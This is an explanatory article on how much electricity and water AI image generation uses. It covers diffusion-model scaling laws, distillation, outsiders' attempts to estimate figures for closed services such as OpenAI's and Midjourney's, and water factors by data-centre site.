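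Whether an image takes more energy than a text answer can depend on the text model, even without reasoning. MIT Technology Review tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, doubling the GPU's energy figure as it did for images. The version with 8 billion parameters used 114 joules per answer, a twentieth of the energy for a 25-step image. The version with 405 billion parameters used 6,706 joules (1.86 Wh), about 50% more than a 50-step image.

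## Why does one image cost more than another?

Some images use more energy than others mainly because they need many more runs of the denoising network, and each run takes more computation when the picture is larger. On a single GPU, one model can use 70 times as much energy for a large picture made with many runs as for a small one made with few. Switching between models can make almost as much difference.

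### Counting the arithmetic

Generating an image requires computation for text encoding, denoising and decoding. Denoising accounts for most of it, so Iyengar and colleagues ignore the other two stages when they predict energy use. They measure computation by counting floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication.

The work in one step depends on the size of the network and the size of the picture. Most recent generators use a transformer, which divides the compressed picture into patches and treats each one as a token. In the models they tested, one patch covers 16 × 16 pixels of the finished picture, so a 256 × 256 image has 256 patches and a 1024 × 1024 image has 4,096. The words of the prompt pass through the network as extra tokens. For each token, one step takes roughly

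2P + 2Ldn operations

where P is the number of parameters, L the number of tokens, d the width of the attention layers and n the number of layers. The first part is one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The second part comes from attention, in which the network compares each token with all the others, so it grows as the picture gets larger.

In Qwen-Image, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters, attention accounts for about a tenth of the arithmetic for a 1024 × 1024 picture, by the formula. At ordinary sizes, four times the pixels therefore requires only slightly more than four times the arithmetic. At 4096 × 4096, attention would account for nearly two-thirds, and the picture would need about 40 times the arithmetic of a 1024 × 1024 one for 16 times the pixels. A service can avoid much of this by generating a smaller picture and enlarging it with a program that needs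 less computation.

### From arithmetic to energy

Operations are not watt-hours, and a GPU that spends its time waiting for data can use a lot of energy on little arithmetic. Iyengar and colleagues therefore measured how closely the two are related. They fitted this law to their measurements:

energy = A × C^α × precision factor × GPU factor × (pixels ÷ 256)^β

C is the number of operations, doubled when guidance is on, and A is a constant. If α is 1, doubling the number of operations doubles the energy. The last term corrects for image sizes that the GPU handles either more or less efficiently than expected from the operation count.

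The tests covered Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Flux and Qwen-Image on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the A4000 and A6000 workstation cards. The number of steps ranged from 10 to 50, and the image size from 256 × 256 to 1024 × 1024. The tests also compared runs with and without guidance, and 16-bit with 32-bit numbers. Only the A100 was tested on the full set of combinations, and Qwen-Image was too big to run in 32-bit at all.

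On the A100, α was 0.969 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 0.989 for Flux and 0.992 for Qwen-Image, so doubling the arithmetic multiplied energy use by 1.96 to 1.99. This is good evidence that calculation, rather than waiting for memory, determines how much energy most diffusion images use. The choice of GPU raised or lowered energy use at every amount of arithmetic. For the same job, the A6000 used about 57% more energy than the A100 with Flux and 36% more with Stable Diffusion 3.5.

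The law explained over 92% of the variation in energy for each of these three models, but some of that variation was easy to predict, because the researchers varied the number of images in a run from 25 to 100, and four times as many images take about four times the energy. They also ran a harder test, predicting energy use for models left out of the fitting. Laws fitted to two of the three transformer models predicted the third well, except for Qwen-Image's smallest pictures. For Stable Diffusion 2, which uses an older type of network called a U-Net, the laws fitted to transformer models ranked the jobs correctly by energy use but predicted the amounts less accurately.

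The study's energy figures cover only the GPU and exclude idle power, so they mostly underestimate the electricity a data centre uses per image. They are better suited to comparing settings.

### What each setting does

The table below starts with the smallest job in the study and changes one setting at a time. The multipliers come from Iyengar and colleagues' 16-bit measurements on the A100.

| Model | 10 steps, 256 × 256, no guidance | Raise to 50 steps | Add guidance | Raise to 1024 × 1024 | Resulting energy |
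|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.009 Wh | × 4.5 | × 1.2 | × 7.8 | 0.36 Wh |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.040 Wh | × 4.7 | × 1.6 | × 6.8 | 2.09 Wh |
| Flux | 0.082 Wh | × 4.5 | × 2.0 | × 5.8 | 4.28 Wh |
| Qwen-Image | 0.051 Wh | × 4.9 | × 1.9 | × 7.4 | 3.58 Wh |

With Qwen-Image, using five times the steps, 16 times the pixels and guidance (which runs the network twice per step instead of once) should multiply the energy by 160. Measured energy use rose from 0.051 to 3.58 Wh, a factor of 70. The extra steps and guidance raised it by almost exactly the expected amount, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the pixels, which raised it by 7.4 times instead of 16.

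At 50 steps without guidance, Qwen-Image used 899 joules per image at 256 × 256 pixels, 2,010 at 512 × 512, 3,530 at 768 × 768 and 6,630 at 1024 × 1024. Plotted against the number of pixels, these points lie roughly on a straight line that starts at about 500 joules rather than zero. More than half of the energy for the smallest image therefore has little to do with its size.

The fixed energy use must recur at every step, because five times the steps raised the total by 4.9 times. Text encoding and decoding happen only once per image, so they can't account for it. The most likely explanation is that the GPU has to fetch the model's 20 billion parameters from memory each time the network runs, however few patches there are to process. Iyengar and colleagues also suspect memory, and their correction for picture size has the largest effect on Qwen-Image. With the correction, the law gives a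 factor of about 69, although this is a fit to the same data and not a prediction.

Flux's small images use a lot of energy for their size for a different reason. The model processes 512 text tokens at every step, regardless of the prompt, so at 256 × 256 two-thirds of the tokens are text. Going to 1024 × 1024 multiplies the pixels by 16 but the total tokens by only six, and energy use rose by a factor of 5.8.

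Text tokens also help explain why Flux, with 12 billion parameters, used more energy than Qwen-Image, with 20 billion. Another reason is that every layer of Qwen-Image has separate parameters for text and picture, so each token passes through only about half of them. According to the formula, Flux does about 8% more arithmetic than Qwen-Image for a 1024 × 1024 picture.

Guidance adds a second run of the model without the prompt, but this doesn't always double the energy use. Stable Diffusion 2 processes both runs together as a batch of two. At 256 × 256, one run left much of the A100 GPU unused, and adding the second raised energy use by only 17%. At 1024 × 1024, the GPU was busier and guidance raised energy use by 72%.

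The doubling in the table is mostly hypothetical for Flux. Its developer trained the downloadable version, FLUX.1-dev, to take the strength of guidance as an input and produce the guided result directly. The model then needs one run per step instead of two, as *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* (2026) explains. Iyengar and colleagues ran it twice anyway to measure how much energy full guidance would use. For ordinary use, 2.1 Wh, the figure without the second run, is the better one for a 50-step, 1024 × 1024 Flux image on their A100.

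The study contains two errors. It gives both 18,300 joules and 0.051 Wh as the energy for one Qwen-Image picture, but 18,300 joules is the energy for 100 pictures. Its conclusion also says that consumption spans "three orders of magnitude" and cites the Qwen-Image range as an example, but that range is a factor of 70, which is less than two orders of magnitude. The phrase does fit the range across all four models, from 0.009 Wh for Stable Diffusion 2 at its smallest setting to 33.6 Wh for Flux at its largest in 32-bit precision, a combination few people would have reason to use. heise online misreports the size of the 0.051 Wh picture as 512 × 512 pixels. At that size, Qwen-Image used at least 0.12 Wh.

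### Seventeen models on one graphics card

In June 2025, Bertazzini and colleagues reported tests of 17 open-weight models, each run 540 times on the same RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Energy use ranged from 0.086 to 4.08 Wh per image, a spread that differences in hardware can't explain.

Resolution had a much less regular effect on energy use than the formula implies. Doubling the width and height, which gives four times the pixels, multiplied energy use by between 1.3 and 4.7, depending on the model. In all four models that Iyengar and colleagues tested in 16-bit, going from 512 × 512 to 1024 × 1024 without guidance multiplied it by between 3.0 and 3.3. A model that leaves much of the GPU unused at the smaller size can process more patches with only modestly more energy, while one that spends much of its time on attention can use more than four times as much. Assuming that doubling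 the width and height quadruples energy use is a fair first guess for a large model, but it can be badly wrong for a particular one.

Models built on a U-Net tended to use less energy than transformers, but this may be due more to their size than their design. U-Nets are mostly older and smaller. Stable Diffusion 2 has 865 million parameters, while the three transformers in the A100 tests have 8 to 20 billion. A formula fitted only to transformers could still rank Stable Diffusion 2's jobs correctly by energy use, so the saving probably comes mainly from doing less arithmetic.

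The length and content of the prompt made no statistically significant difference to energy use. The compute formula predicts this, since encoding the text takes little work and happens only once, and many models pad or cut every prompt to the same length. Qwen-Image is a partial exception because it passes on only as many tokens as the prompt contains. The prompts in the A100 tests averaged 12 tokens. Based on token count, a 500-token prompt would add about 12% to the work for a 1024 × 1024 picture and nearly triple it at 256 × 256, though energy use would rise less because each step has a fixed overhead.

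Bertazzini and colleagues also scored the pictures with standard measures of image quality and found that some of the best came from some of the most efficient models. Within one model, more steps usually improve the picture up to a point, but a person choosing between models doesn't have to use more electricity to get a better image.

### Precision and compression

Computers can store each number in a model with more or fewer bits. In tests by Iyengar and colleagues, 32-bit Flux used nearly eight times as much energy as 16-bit Flux to generate the largest picture, although the amount of data only doubled. They attribute this to the A100's Tensor Cores, circuits designed for fast low-precision arithmetic. Most users already save this energy because 16-bit is the normal choice.

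Bertazzini and colleagues found that compressing a model to 8 bits, which is called quantization, often raised energy use instead of lowering it. Measurements of language models point to a possible reason. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, 8-bit versions used more energy than 16-bit ones in all seven comparisons with batches of 8 to 16 requests, typically by 30%. With batches of 65 to 256, they used less in 11 of 12 comparisons, typically by 11%. Converting numbers to 8 bits and back takes extra operations, and the faster 8-bit arithmetic makes up for them only when the GPU has enough work.

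Something similar probably happened on the RTX 4090. Some software also stores the parameters in 8 bits but converts them back to 16 before calculating, which saves memory but adds work. Many home users compress models this way to fit a large one on a card with little memory. It should save energy only where the chip calculates in 8 bits and the conversions use little energy.

### Models that need fewer steps

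The number of steps affects energy use most directly, since energy falls almost in proportion to it, but stopping an ordinary model early makes the picture worse. *FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026), a study of how to catch companies that secretly swap in a cheaper generator, estimated that the GPU running one diffusion model used 355 joules (0.10 Wh) at 20 steps, 205 at 10 and 111 at 5. The score for how well the picture matched the prompt fell slightly with the first halving, from 0.296 to 0.280, and much more with the second, to 0.241.

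Distillation is meant to avoid this loss. Developers use the original model, the teacher, to train a second one, the student, to produce a similar picture in far fewer steps. In one family of methods, the student learns to follow the teacher's path from noise to picture in larger steps, for example 8 instead of 50. In another, the student can take a different path, and training pushes its pictures as a group to resemble the teacher's. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generators, calls distillation the dominant way to get below ten steps and notes that developers increasingly build it into a model's training from the start.

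Guidance can be distilled too, as in FLUX.1-dev, and the two savings multiply. *Reflective Flow Sampling Enhancement* (2026) points out that a network distilled this way no longer produces a separate result without the prompt, so some techniques for improving pictures stop working.

Distillation can greatly reduce the number of network runs an image needs. The full version of *Z-Image* (2025), a 6-billion-parameter model, needs about 100 runs per image with guidance, while its distilled Turbo version needs eight steps. *TwinFlow* (2025) reduces Qwen-Image from 100 runs to one or two. If each run used as much energy as it did in Iyengar and colleagues' tests on the A100, a two-run image at 1024 × 1024 would take under 0.1 Wh, compared with 3.58 Wh for the original with 50 steps and guidance. The lower figure is a calculation. Papers on distilled models usually report time, and energy measurements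 are scarce.

Cutting the number of steps can reduce generation time by a much smaller percentage. *Four-Step Text-Bearing Image Generation via Distillation with Local Response Regularization* (2026) reduced GLM-Image, the hybrid that generates tokens before denoising, from 50 steps to 4, a 92% cut. On an A100, the time per picture fell by 70.1%, from 5.8 seconds to about 1.7. The paper treats the total as a fixed time plus a time per step. Solving for the two gives about 0.09 seconds per step and 1.4 seconds for everything else, including the language model's part of the job. The fixed part rose from a quarter of the total time to four-fifths, so removing the last four steps would save only about another third of a second.

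A pure diffusion model has less fixed work, so it gains more from fewer network runs. *Fast and Useful* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for FLUX.2-klein at 512 × 512 on an H100. The original model took 0.57 seconds per picture with 20 network runs and no guidance, while a modified version of the distilled model took 0.10 seconds with two runs. Even at its full 700 watts throughout, the GPU would use about 0.11 Wh per picture with the original and 0.02 Wh with the modified version.

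Making the fast version also used energy. Bartkowiak and colleagues used 5.7 hours of H100 time on their modification, and the fast version would save that much time over the 20-run original after about 44,000 pictures. The 5.7 hours exclude training the distilled model they started from, which was a much larger job. For a popular model, the energy used in either step is probably small when divided among all the pictures people make.

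Models trained to imitate a slower model in fewer steps now mostly score close to the original on standard tests. The four-step version of *SeFi-Image* (2026) typically scores 1 to 4 points lower than the full-step version. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes a two-step version of Z-Image that comes close to the eight-step version on nearly every measure but is still slightly worse at drawing text.

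Those tests mostly rate one picture at a time, so they can miss a loss of variety, which a user may notice only when generating several pictures of the same subject. Bartkowiak and colleagues trained image classifiers entirely on generated pictures and then tested them on real photographs. Classifiers trained on pictures from the original FLUX.2-klein got 37.2% right across 1,000 categories, compared with 8.4% for the standard distilled version. Their modified version used even fewer steps than the standard distilled one and reached 34.2%, so the small number of steps was not the main cause of the drop. Much of it came from strong guidance in the early steps, which makes pictures of the same subject look alike.

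Few-step models are also small and fast enough for phones. *DreamLite* (2026) makes a 1024 × 1024 picture in close to one second on a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 phone chip, using four steps of about a tenth of a second each. It runs its denoising network in 8-bit arithmetic. The developers did not measure energy, but if the phone drew 10 watts for that second, the picture would take about 0.003 Wh. The timing relies on prompts encoded in advance, because the 2-billion-parameter text encoder, now the most demanding part of the process, is still too slow to run on the phone.

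## Can outsiders work out the figure for ChatGPT, Gemini or Midjourney?

Outsiders can set rough limits on the electricity a commercial generator uses to make an image, but the limits are too far apart to be much use. For example, an estimate based on response time ranges from 0.14 to 18 Wh for one fast image from OpenAI. Each estimation method requires at least one fact that only the company knows.

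### What an estimate needs

OpenAI's newest image model is a fair test, because the company documents it for developers in some detail. *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the model on 4 November in two versions, Flare for speed and Sunburst for detailed work. The table compares what an estimate needs with what OpenAI publishes, mostly in its *Image generation* guide.

| Fact | Why it matters | What OpenAI publishes |
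|---|---|---|
| Model size and design | Sets the work in each run of the network | Nothing |
| Steps or tokens per image | Sets the number of runs | Billable tokens, which may not match runs |
| Type and number of chips | Sets the power | Nothing |
| Batch size and idle time | Sets how many images share that power | Nothing |
| Extra models and planning | Adds work before and after drawing | That they exist, but not how much work they do |
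| Response time | A rough clue to all of the above | As little as six seconds, and up to two minutes for complex prompts |

Some image generators reason before they draw, and the reasoning could use more electricity than the drawing. Among open-weight models, a long reasoning answer took about four times the GPU energy of a 25-step image from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning and web searches. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro also reasons before it draws. Images 2.6 has a complexity setting that controls how much the model plans first, and the setting is at its highest level unless a developer changes it.

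Safety checks add to the electricity and water used. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* system card, the checks for the previous version included a separate reasoning model. Outsiders can't tell how big that model is or how long it reasons.

Google and Midjourney give outsiders less information. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes its image models as built on Gemini, and Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* gives Gemini 3.1 Flash Image as Google's other name for Nano Banana 2. An analyst can identify the model's family from this, but not its size. Midjourney had published no consumption data when heise online reported on the energy scaling law for diffusion models.

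### What the token counts give away

OpenAI charges for images by the token, and its older prices give a clue to how its earlier image models worked. For the GPT Image models before gpt-image-2, OpenAI lists 272 tokens for a low-quality 1024 × 1024-pixel picture, 1,056 for medium quality and 4,160 for high. These numbers fit grids of 16, 32 and 64 tokens a side, with one extra token for each row. The counts for portrait and landscape pictures fit the same pattern. The tokens were therefore almost certainly pieces of the picture, and OpenAI confirms that time and cost rose in proportion to the number of tokens.

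This allows a crude energy estimate. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, open-weight language models used about 0.26 joules of GPU energy per token for ordinary answers and 0.66 for reasoning. If an image token took as much energy as a text token, a high-quality image would need about 0.3 to 0.8 Wh and a low-quality one 0.02 to 0.05 Wh. But OpenAI's model could be much larger or smaller than the ones in that study, and the estimate leaves out the energy used to turn the tokens into pixels.

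Batch size also matters far more for a generator like this, which produces one token at a time, than for a diffusion model. The 0.3 Wh estimate comes from efficient, heavily batched tests. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports a 40-fold saving from batching. If that applied here, the same picture could take more than 10 Wh without batching, although a busy service would be unlikely to run that way.

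With the newest models, even the number of runs is uncertain, because the token may now be mainly a unit of billing. OpenAI charges $30 per million "billable tokens" for GPT-Image-2.6, and the price calculator in its guide shows an example of 823 tokens. Since 823 is prime, no grid with one extra token per row can produce it. OpenAI also notes that a larger picture can sometimes take fewer tokens than a smaller one at the same quality.

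### Scaling up from open-weight models

The scaling law of Iyengar and colleagues predicts a diffusion model's energy use from the amount of arithmetic it does. heise online wrote that this makes estimates possible for closed systems such as DALL·E and Midjourney, which is true in principle, but outsiders would still need to know how much arithmetic those systems do. The researchers could calculate this for the models they studied only because those models were open-weight.

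If Midjourney runs a diffusion model with 5 to 20 billion parameters for 4 to 50 steps, which are reasonable assumptions for a 2026 generator, the amount of arithmetic per image could vary 50-fold. The range widens to 100-fold because outsiders also don't know whether the model runs twice per step for guidance.

An analyst could instead use one open-weight model as a stand-in, but the estimate would depend largely on which model they picked. The 17 models that Bertazzini and colleagues tested on one graphics card differed by a factor of 47. The law doesn't apply to generators that work by tokens, because it was fitted only to diffusion models.

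### Working back from the response time

A customer can always time how long an image takes to arrive. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, estimates training energy by multiplying GPU hours by power and by PUE, the ratio of a data center's total energy use to that of its computing equipment. The same calculation works for an image. The paper says a GPU typically draws 60–80% of its rated power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts.

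The example below uses six seconds, the fastest time OpenAI gives for Flare at low quality. It assumes that OpenAI uses H100s and that the GPUs work on the image the whole time.

| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs working on the image | 1 | 8 |
| Images sharing those GPUs | 8 | 1 |
| Power per GPU | 420 W | 700 W |
| Rest of the server, per GPU | 200 W | 200 W |
| PUE | 1.09 | 1.52 |
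| **Energy per image** | **0.14 Wh** | **18 Wh** |

In the low case, one GPU and its share of the server draw 620 watts for six seconds, using 3,720 joules. Dividing by eight images and multiplying by the PUE to include the building's overhead gives about 507 joules per image. In the high case, eight GPUs and their server draw 7,200 watts while making a single image, which uses about 65,700 joules including overhead.

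The high result is 130 times the low one. Most of that gap comes from the number of GPUs per image and the number of images per GPU, which together account for a factor of 64. Better information about power or cooling would do little to narrow the range. The true figure could also fall outside it, because OpenAI may use other chips and the calculation leaves out idle machines.

Response time can also be misleading when comparing the energy use of two versions or two companies. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announced that waiting times had fallen by up to 50%, and Images 2.6 is 50% faster again. If OpenAI did this by using fewer steps, the energy per image fell too. If it spread each image over more GPUs or used smaller batches, the energy per image may have stayed the same or risen.

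The same problem affects PhotoWorkout's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 vs Gemini Nano Banana 2*, a hands-on test in which OpenAI's model took 97 to 149 seconds per image and Google's was five to ten times faster. Outsiders can't tell from these times which image used more electricity without knowing how many chips each company used.

### Working back from the price

Scope3's *Measure What Matters* estimates emissions from closed models using a statistical model fitted to measurements of open-weight ones, with the price of each service as one of the inputs. It gives 0.40 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a low-quality GPT-4o image, 1.50 for medium and 5.63 for high. Scope3 sells carbon accounting, so it has a commercial interest in producing a number, and its report is a starting point for further research, but not strong evidence.

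The figures for low and high quality differ by a factor of 14. OpenAI's token counts for the same settings differ by a factor of 15, so the comparison between settings mostly reproduces the token counts in its price list. The absolute figures are much less certain. If all 5.63 grams came from electricity at 400 grams per kWh, the high-quality image would have used 14 Wh, whereas the token estimate is 0.5 to 1.3 Wh, even after allowing for the rest of the data centre with TokWatt's factor of 1.72.

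Scope3 justifies the method by describing energy as the main cost of running a model. OpenAI's prices make this very hard to believe. The 823-token example costs about 2.5 cents, which would buy roughly 250 Wh at 10 cents per kWh. If an image takes 1 Wh, the electricity would cost about a hundredth of a cent, or 0.4% of the price. The rest has to cover hardware, staff, research and any profit.

A better argument for the method is that GPU time costs money and uses electricity, so price and energy should rise together. This probably holds reasonably well when many companies compete to host the same open-weight model. But a company with a closed model can charge whatever customers will pay. OpenAI, for example, doesn't charge extra for higher complexity, although the additional planning takes computation, and it charges the same rate per token for Flare and the slower Sunburst. On OpenAI's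 forum, a developer complained in *OpenAI must document the input image pricing of gpt-image-2 (so I did)* that the company didn't explain how it billed for images that users upload for editing.

Price is more useful for setting an upper limit on electricity use, though the limit is too high to rule out much. Unless OpenAI sells images at a heavy loss, the 823-token example can't take much more than 250 Wh.

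### Calculators

Online calculators combine these methods and give a single number, which hides most of the guesswork. EcoLogits bases its estimates on a model's size and the length of its output, but it has to assume the size of closed language models. Its *Supplemental material* warns that the data "might not be accurate". RESET's *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models* found similar warnings throughout the calculator.

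EcoLogits probably does not cover images. Institut du Numérique Responsable's *EcoLogits* page lists text, image and video, but a user trying to assess Nano Banana found nothing for images or video, according to the forum post *How to measure carbon emissions for image / video AI generated?*. EcoLogits' own spreadsheet supports the user's account, since it discusses assumptions about language models.

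Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, a newer tool, takes a more careful approach. It compares the observed performance of closed models with that of open-weight models on known hardware, and uses the closest matches to estimate a range. Its developers ran more than 2,400 tests, and its results include idle machines, which most estimates leave out. The current version covers only text. An image version would improve on picking a single stand-in, but two services can perform alike while running on different numbers of chips, so the uncertainty in the response-time example would remain.

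Other calculators are less rigorous. Know Your Compute's *Image Generation* page estimates that someone who makes 25 images a day with GPT-4o uses 41.1 kWh a year, or 4.5 Wh per image. It attributes the high figure to the many passes of a diffusion process, although OpenAI describes the generator as autoregressive. The site's *Video Generation* page uses 500 Wh per clip for OpenAI's Sora, based on estimates that range from 20 to 1,000 Wh, and then ranks Sora 150th out of 152 models.

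### How Stable Diffusion's figure became ChatGPT's

The best-known figure for a ChatGPT image, 4,402 joules, is actually MIT Technology Review's figure for a 50-step image from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. TechRadar presented it as the energy for one high-quality image from ChatGPT, told readers "That number isn't a guess", and wrote that the researchers had "poked around OpenAI's usage".

They had not. The software developer Simon Willison, summarising the same work on his blog, explains that the reporters turned to open models because the companies with popular closed ones refused to share useful numbers. He names the image model as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. TechRadar left out that name, which was the only clue that the figure was for a different company's product. The two generators also worked differently, since Stable Diffusion 3 Medium removes noise from a whole picture and GPT-4o produced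 tokens.

TechRadar then compared the 4,402 joules with the energy used by five household appliances, including an LED bulb lit for seven minutes and an electric toothbrush used for more than three months. The arithmetic is right, which makes the figure look better supported than it is. The article also says that making images takes less energy than writing text. In MIT Technology Review's tests, that was true compared with the largest version of Llama 3.1 but not the smallest.

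The figure could still be close. It equals 1.22 Wh, which is well inside the range from the response-time example, but that range is wide enough to include almost any other guess.

### What media companies learned about AI video

Companies that buy AI services face the same gap when they try to add up their own emissions. In June 2026 the Carbon Trust, a climate consultancy, published *The carbon impact of AI video generation* for DIMPACT, a group of media companies. The BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify, which have an interest in how AI production compares with ordinary filming, paid for it. The Carbon Trust describes the findings as its own independent views, and its expert advisers included Luccioni.

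The Carbon Trust's main figure is 50 to 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a 5.4-second clip at 720p on the US grid, covering training, hardware manufacture and generation. Its *New report explores path to better understand and manage AI video emissions* says the figure is for "one specific AI model" and depends heavily on the model, its training and the video settings. If all those emissions came from electricity at 400 grams per kWh, they would correspond to 125 to 250 Wh, so generation alone should take less.

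Further down, the same announcement drops this careful wording and calls the result a figure "for general video generation". *DIMPACT commissions new research to manage the carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), from SLR, the consultancy that runs DIMPACT, leaves out the reference to one model, though it says that the result depends on the model's design. A reader could easily apply the number to Sora or Google's Veo.

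The study also covered a real production, a short scene for a streaming series that took more than 2,000 generated clips. If each clip had the same footprint as the modelled one, the scene would have caused 100 to 200 kilograms of emissions. The study found some signs that AI could use less energy than traditional production in certain cases, but the Carbon Trust considers the data too uncertain for a firm conclusion.

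A studio often can't get better data by asking its supplier. The Carbon Trust gives the example of Leonardo, which sells access to other companies' models, including Veo, and may not run the data centre either. One analysis in the study found that 84% of AI use involves models with no environmental disclosure, and only 2% involves models whose developers disclose figures directly. The Carbon Trust therefore wants developers, data-centre operators and customers to agree on rules for what a footprint must count, so that suppliers can publish figures customers can compare.

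## How much water does one image use?

Generating an image with 1.2 Wh of electricity, a reasonable figure for a mid-sized open-weight model, uses roughly 2 to 12 ml of water, depending on the data centre (a teaspoon holds 5 ml). Most of that water evaporates at power plants and reservoirs. Cooling the data centre usually accounts for less than a quarter.

Every figure for the water used to generate one image is an energy figure multiplied by a water factor, so errors in either carry over into the result. No published study appears to have metered the water directly. Bertazzini and colleagues, for example, measured only electricity. Metering the water would be hard because a data centre's water meter covers the whole site, and the power plants may be hundreds of kilometres away.

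### The formula

Li and colleagues give a method that adds the water used on-site for cooling to the water used off-site for electricity:

water = computing energy × (WUE + PUE × litres per kWh of grid electricity)

The PUE applies only to the grid term, because power plants also have to supply the electricity for cooling and power losses, while WUE is already defined per kWh of computing. One litre per kWh equals one millilitre per watt-hour, so the published factors can be multiplied by an image's energy in watt-hours to get millilitres of water.

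The grid factor is an average over the power plants supplying the local grid, weighted by how much electricity each generates. Li and colleagues use the data centre's local grid and ignore contracts for wind or solar power elsewhere, so a company that counts those contracts can report less water for the same image. Their factors cover water consumption, not withdrawal. The formula leaves out the water used to make the hardware, which *ThirstyFLOPS* (2025) adds as a separate "embodied" term.

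### One image at three sites

Microsoft publishes PUE and WUE for individual locations, and Li and colleagues combine these figures with grid factors from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation. Arizona is a good first example because Microsoft cools its data centres there by evaporation, and most of the state's electricity comes from gas, nuclear and coal plants.

The 1.2 Wh includes the building's overhead, so dividing it by Arizona's PUE of 1.18 gives the computing energy, 1.017 Wh. Multiplying that by the WUE of 1.63 gives 1.66 ml of water used on-site. The power plants use 4.96 litres per kWh to supply the full 1.2 Wh, which adds 5.95 ml.

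The table uses the same computing energy for each site. The closed-loop row is hypothetical and assumes a system that evaporates no water and, optimistically, needs no extra electricity.

| Site | PUE | WUE (L/kWh) | Grid (L/kWh) | On-site water | Off-site water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, evaporative cooling | 1.18 | 1.63 | 4.96 | 1.66 ml | 5.95 ml | 7.61 ml |
| Arizona, closed loop | 1.18 | 0 | 4.96 | 0 | 5.95 ml | 5.95 ml |
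| Ireland | 1.19 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 0.02 ml | 1.79 ml | 1.81 ml |

Eliminating evaporation at data centers in Arizona saves only 22% of the water, while moving the work to Ireland saves 76%, mainly because the Irish grid uses less water per kWh. Among the locations in the paper, Microsoft's Washington state sites have the highest water use, at about 12.1 ml, of which 11.1 ml is off-site.

The site data are a few years old. Microsoft (2026) reports that the WUE of its Phoenix data centres improved by 23% in its 2025 financial year. If it improved from a WUE of 1.63, on-site water use would fall to about 1.28 ml, and total water use would fall by only 5%.

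For a US service whose location is unknown, the averages in the paper give about 4.3 ml. Li and colleagues call their rate for US grid electricity, 3.14 litres per kWh, conservative and cite a newer estimate of 4.35, which would raise the total to 5.7 ml. Meta's figure for the electricity its data centres used in 2023, 3.7 litres per kWh, is between those two rates. A fair estimate for a 1.2 Wh image generated in the United States is therefore 4 to 6 ml.

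The water used to generate an image depends on both the site and the model. The 1.2 Wh image uses about seven times as much water in Washington as in Ireland. Measured energy use also varies about 15-fold between models, from 0.2 to 3 Wh, and at any one site water use is proportional to energy use. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* attributes water use to choices about cooling and power generation and argues that policy should target those instead of the AI workload, but for images the workload matters too.

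### On-site figures

A company-wide average WUE can be far below that of the company's hottest sites. Amazon's *2025 Year in Review* reports 0.12 litres per kWh, which comes to 0.12 ml for the same 1.017 Wh of computing. Trellis' *Behind Amazon's industry-leading water efficiency score* reports 0.27 litres per kWh for Microsoft, which comes to 0.27 ml.

Amazon compares itself with an industry average of 0.84. A note in Amazon's *Water stewardship* explains that this is a withdrawal figure, calculated from an estimate of 0.56 for consumption. The calculation assumes that operators drain one litre from a cooling system for every two that evaporate. Using 0.84 in the formula would mix water withdrawn on-site with water consumed at the power plant.

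One French supercomputing centre withdraws 3 million litres of municipal water a year, evaporates half of it and sends the rest to the sewer, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Its WUE is 0.07 litres per kWh based on consumption and would be 0.14 based on withdrawal. By either measure, cooling for one image there would take less than 0.15 ml of water.

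### Why the grid matters so much

Wind turbines and solar panels use almost no water while operating, unlike steam-driven power plants. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that off-site water use can exceed what a data centre uses for cooling. It does so at every site in the table.

Hydropower's water use is harder to count. Water evaporates from the reservoir behind a dam, but many reservoirs also store water for farms and cities, so analysts have to decide how much of that evaporation to attribute to electricity. Washington's very high grid factor, 9.5 litres per kWh, probably reflects its many dams, so the figure of 12.1 ml for an image there is less certain than the 1.8 ml for one in Ireland.

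Low-carbon electricity can still take a lot of water to generate. Li and colleagues tracked Virginia's grid for five days in April 2022 and found almost no correlation (0.06) between its carbon intensity and its water intensity. A company that sends its computing work to whichever grid has the lowest carbon intensity at the moment may therefore use more water or less.

### Heat, season and scarcity

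On-site water use varies widely over the year, which an annual average doesn't show. Cooling towers evaporate more water when the air is hot and humid. Data centres cooled with outdoor air may need no water for most of the year, then a lot during a heatwave, when the local supply is already strained.

Amazon cools its data centres with outdoor air 90% of the time, according to TechRadar. Techzine's *Amazon says its data centers use significantly less water than its competitors* reports that the company uses water only above about 29°C. If nearly all its cooling water is used in the remaining 10% of hours, its WUE in those hours is about 1.2 litres per kWh, ten times the annual average. An image generated on a hot afternoon would then use about 1.2 ml of water on-site, compared with almost none on a cool morning.

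Li and colleagues cite a much higher summer value, 9 litres per kWh at a commercial data centre in Arizona. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.68 kWh of heat, so the heat from 1 kWh of computing can evaporate only about 1.5 litres. Cooling machinery adds some heat, and a system that draws in desert air has to cool that air too, but these are unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. Water drained from the system or a half-empty building may account for some of it. The value is a poor basis for estimating the water used to generate a typical image, even in summer.

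Li and colleagues suggest scheduling AI work for cooler hours, such as midnight. That suits training better than image generation, where a customer is waiting for the picture. An image service could instead send the request to a cooler location if it has spare machines there.

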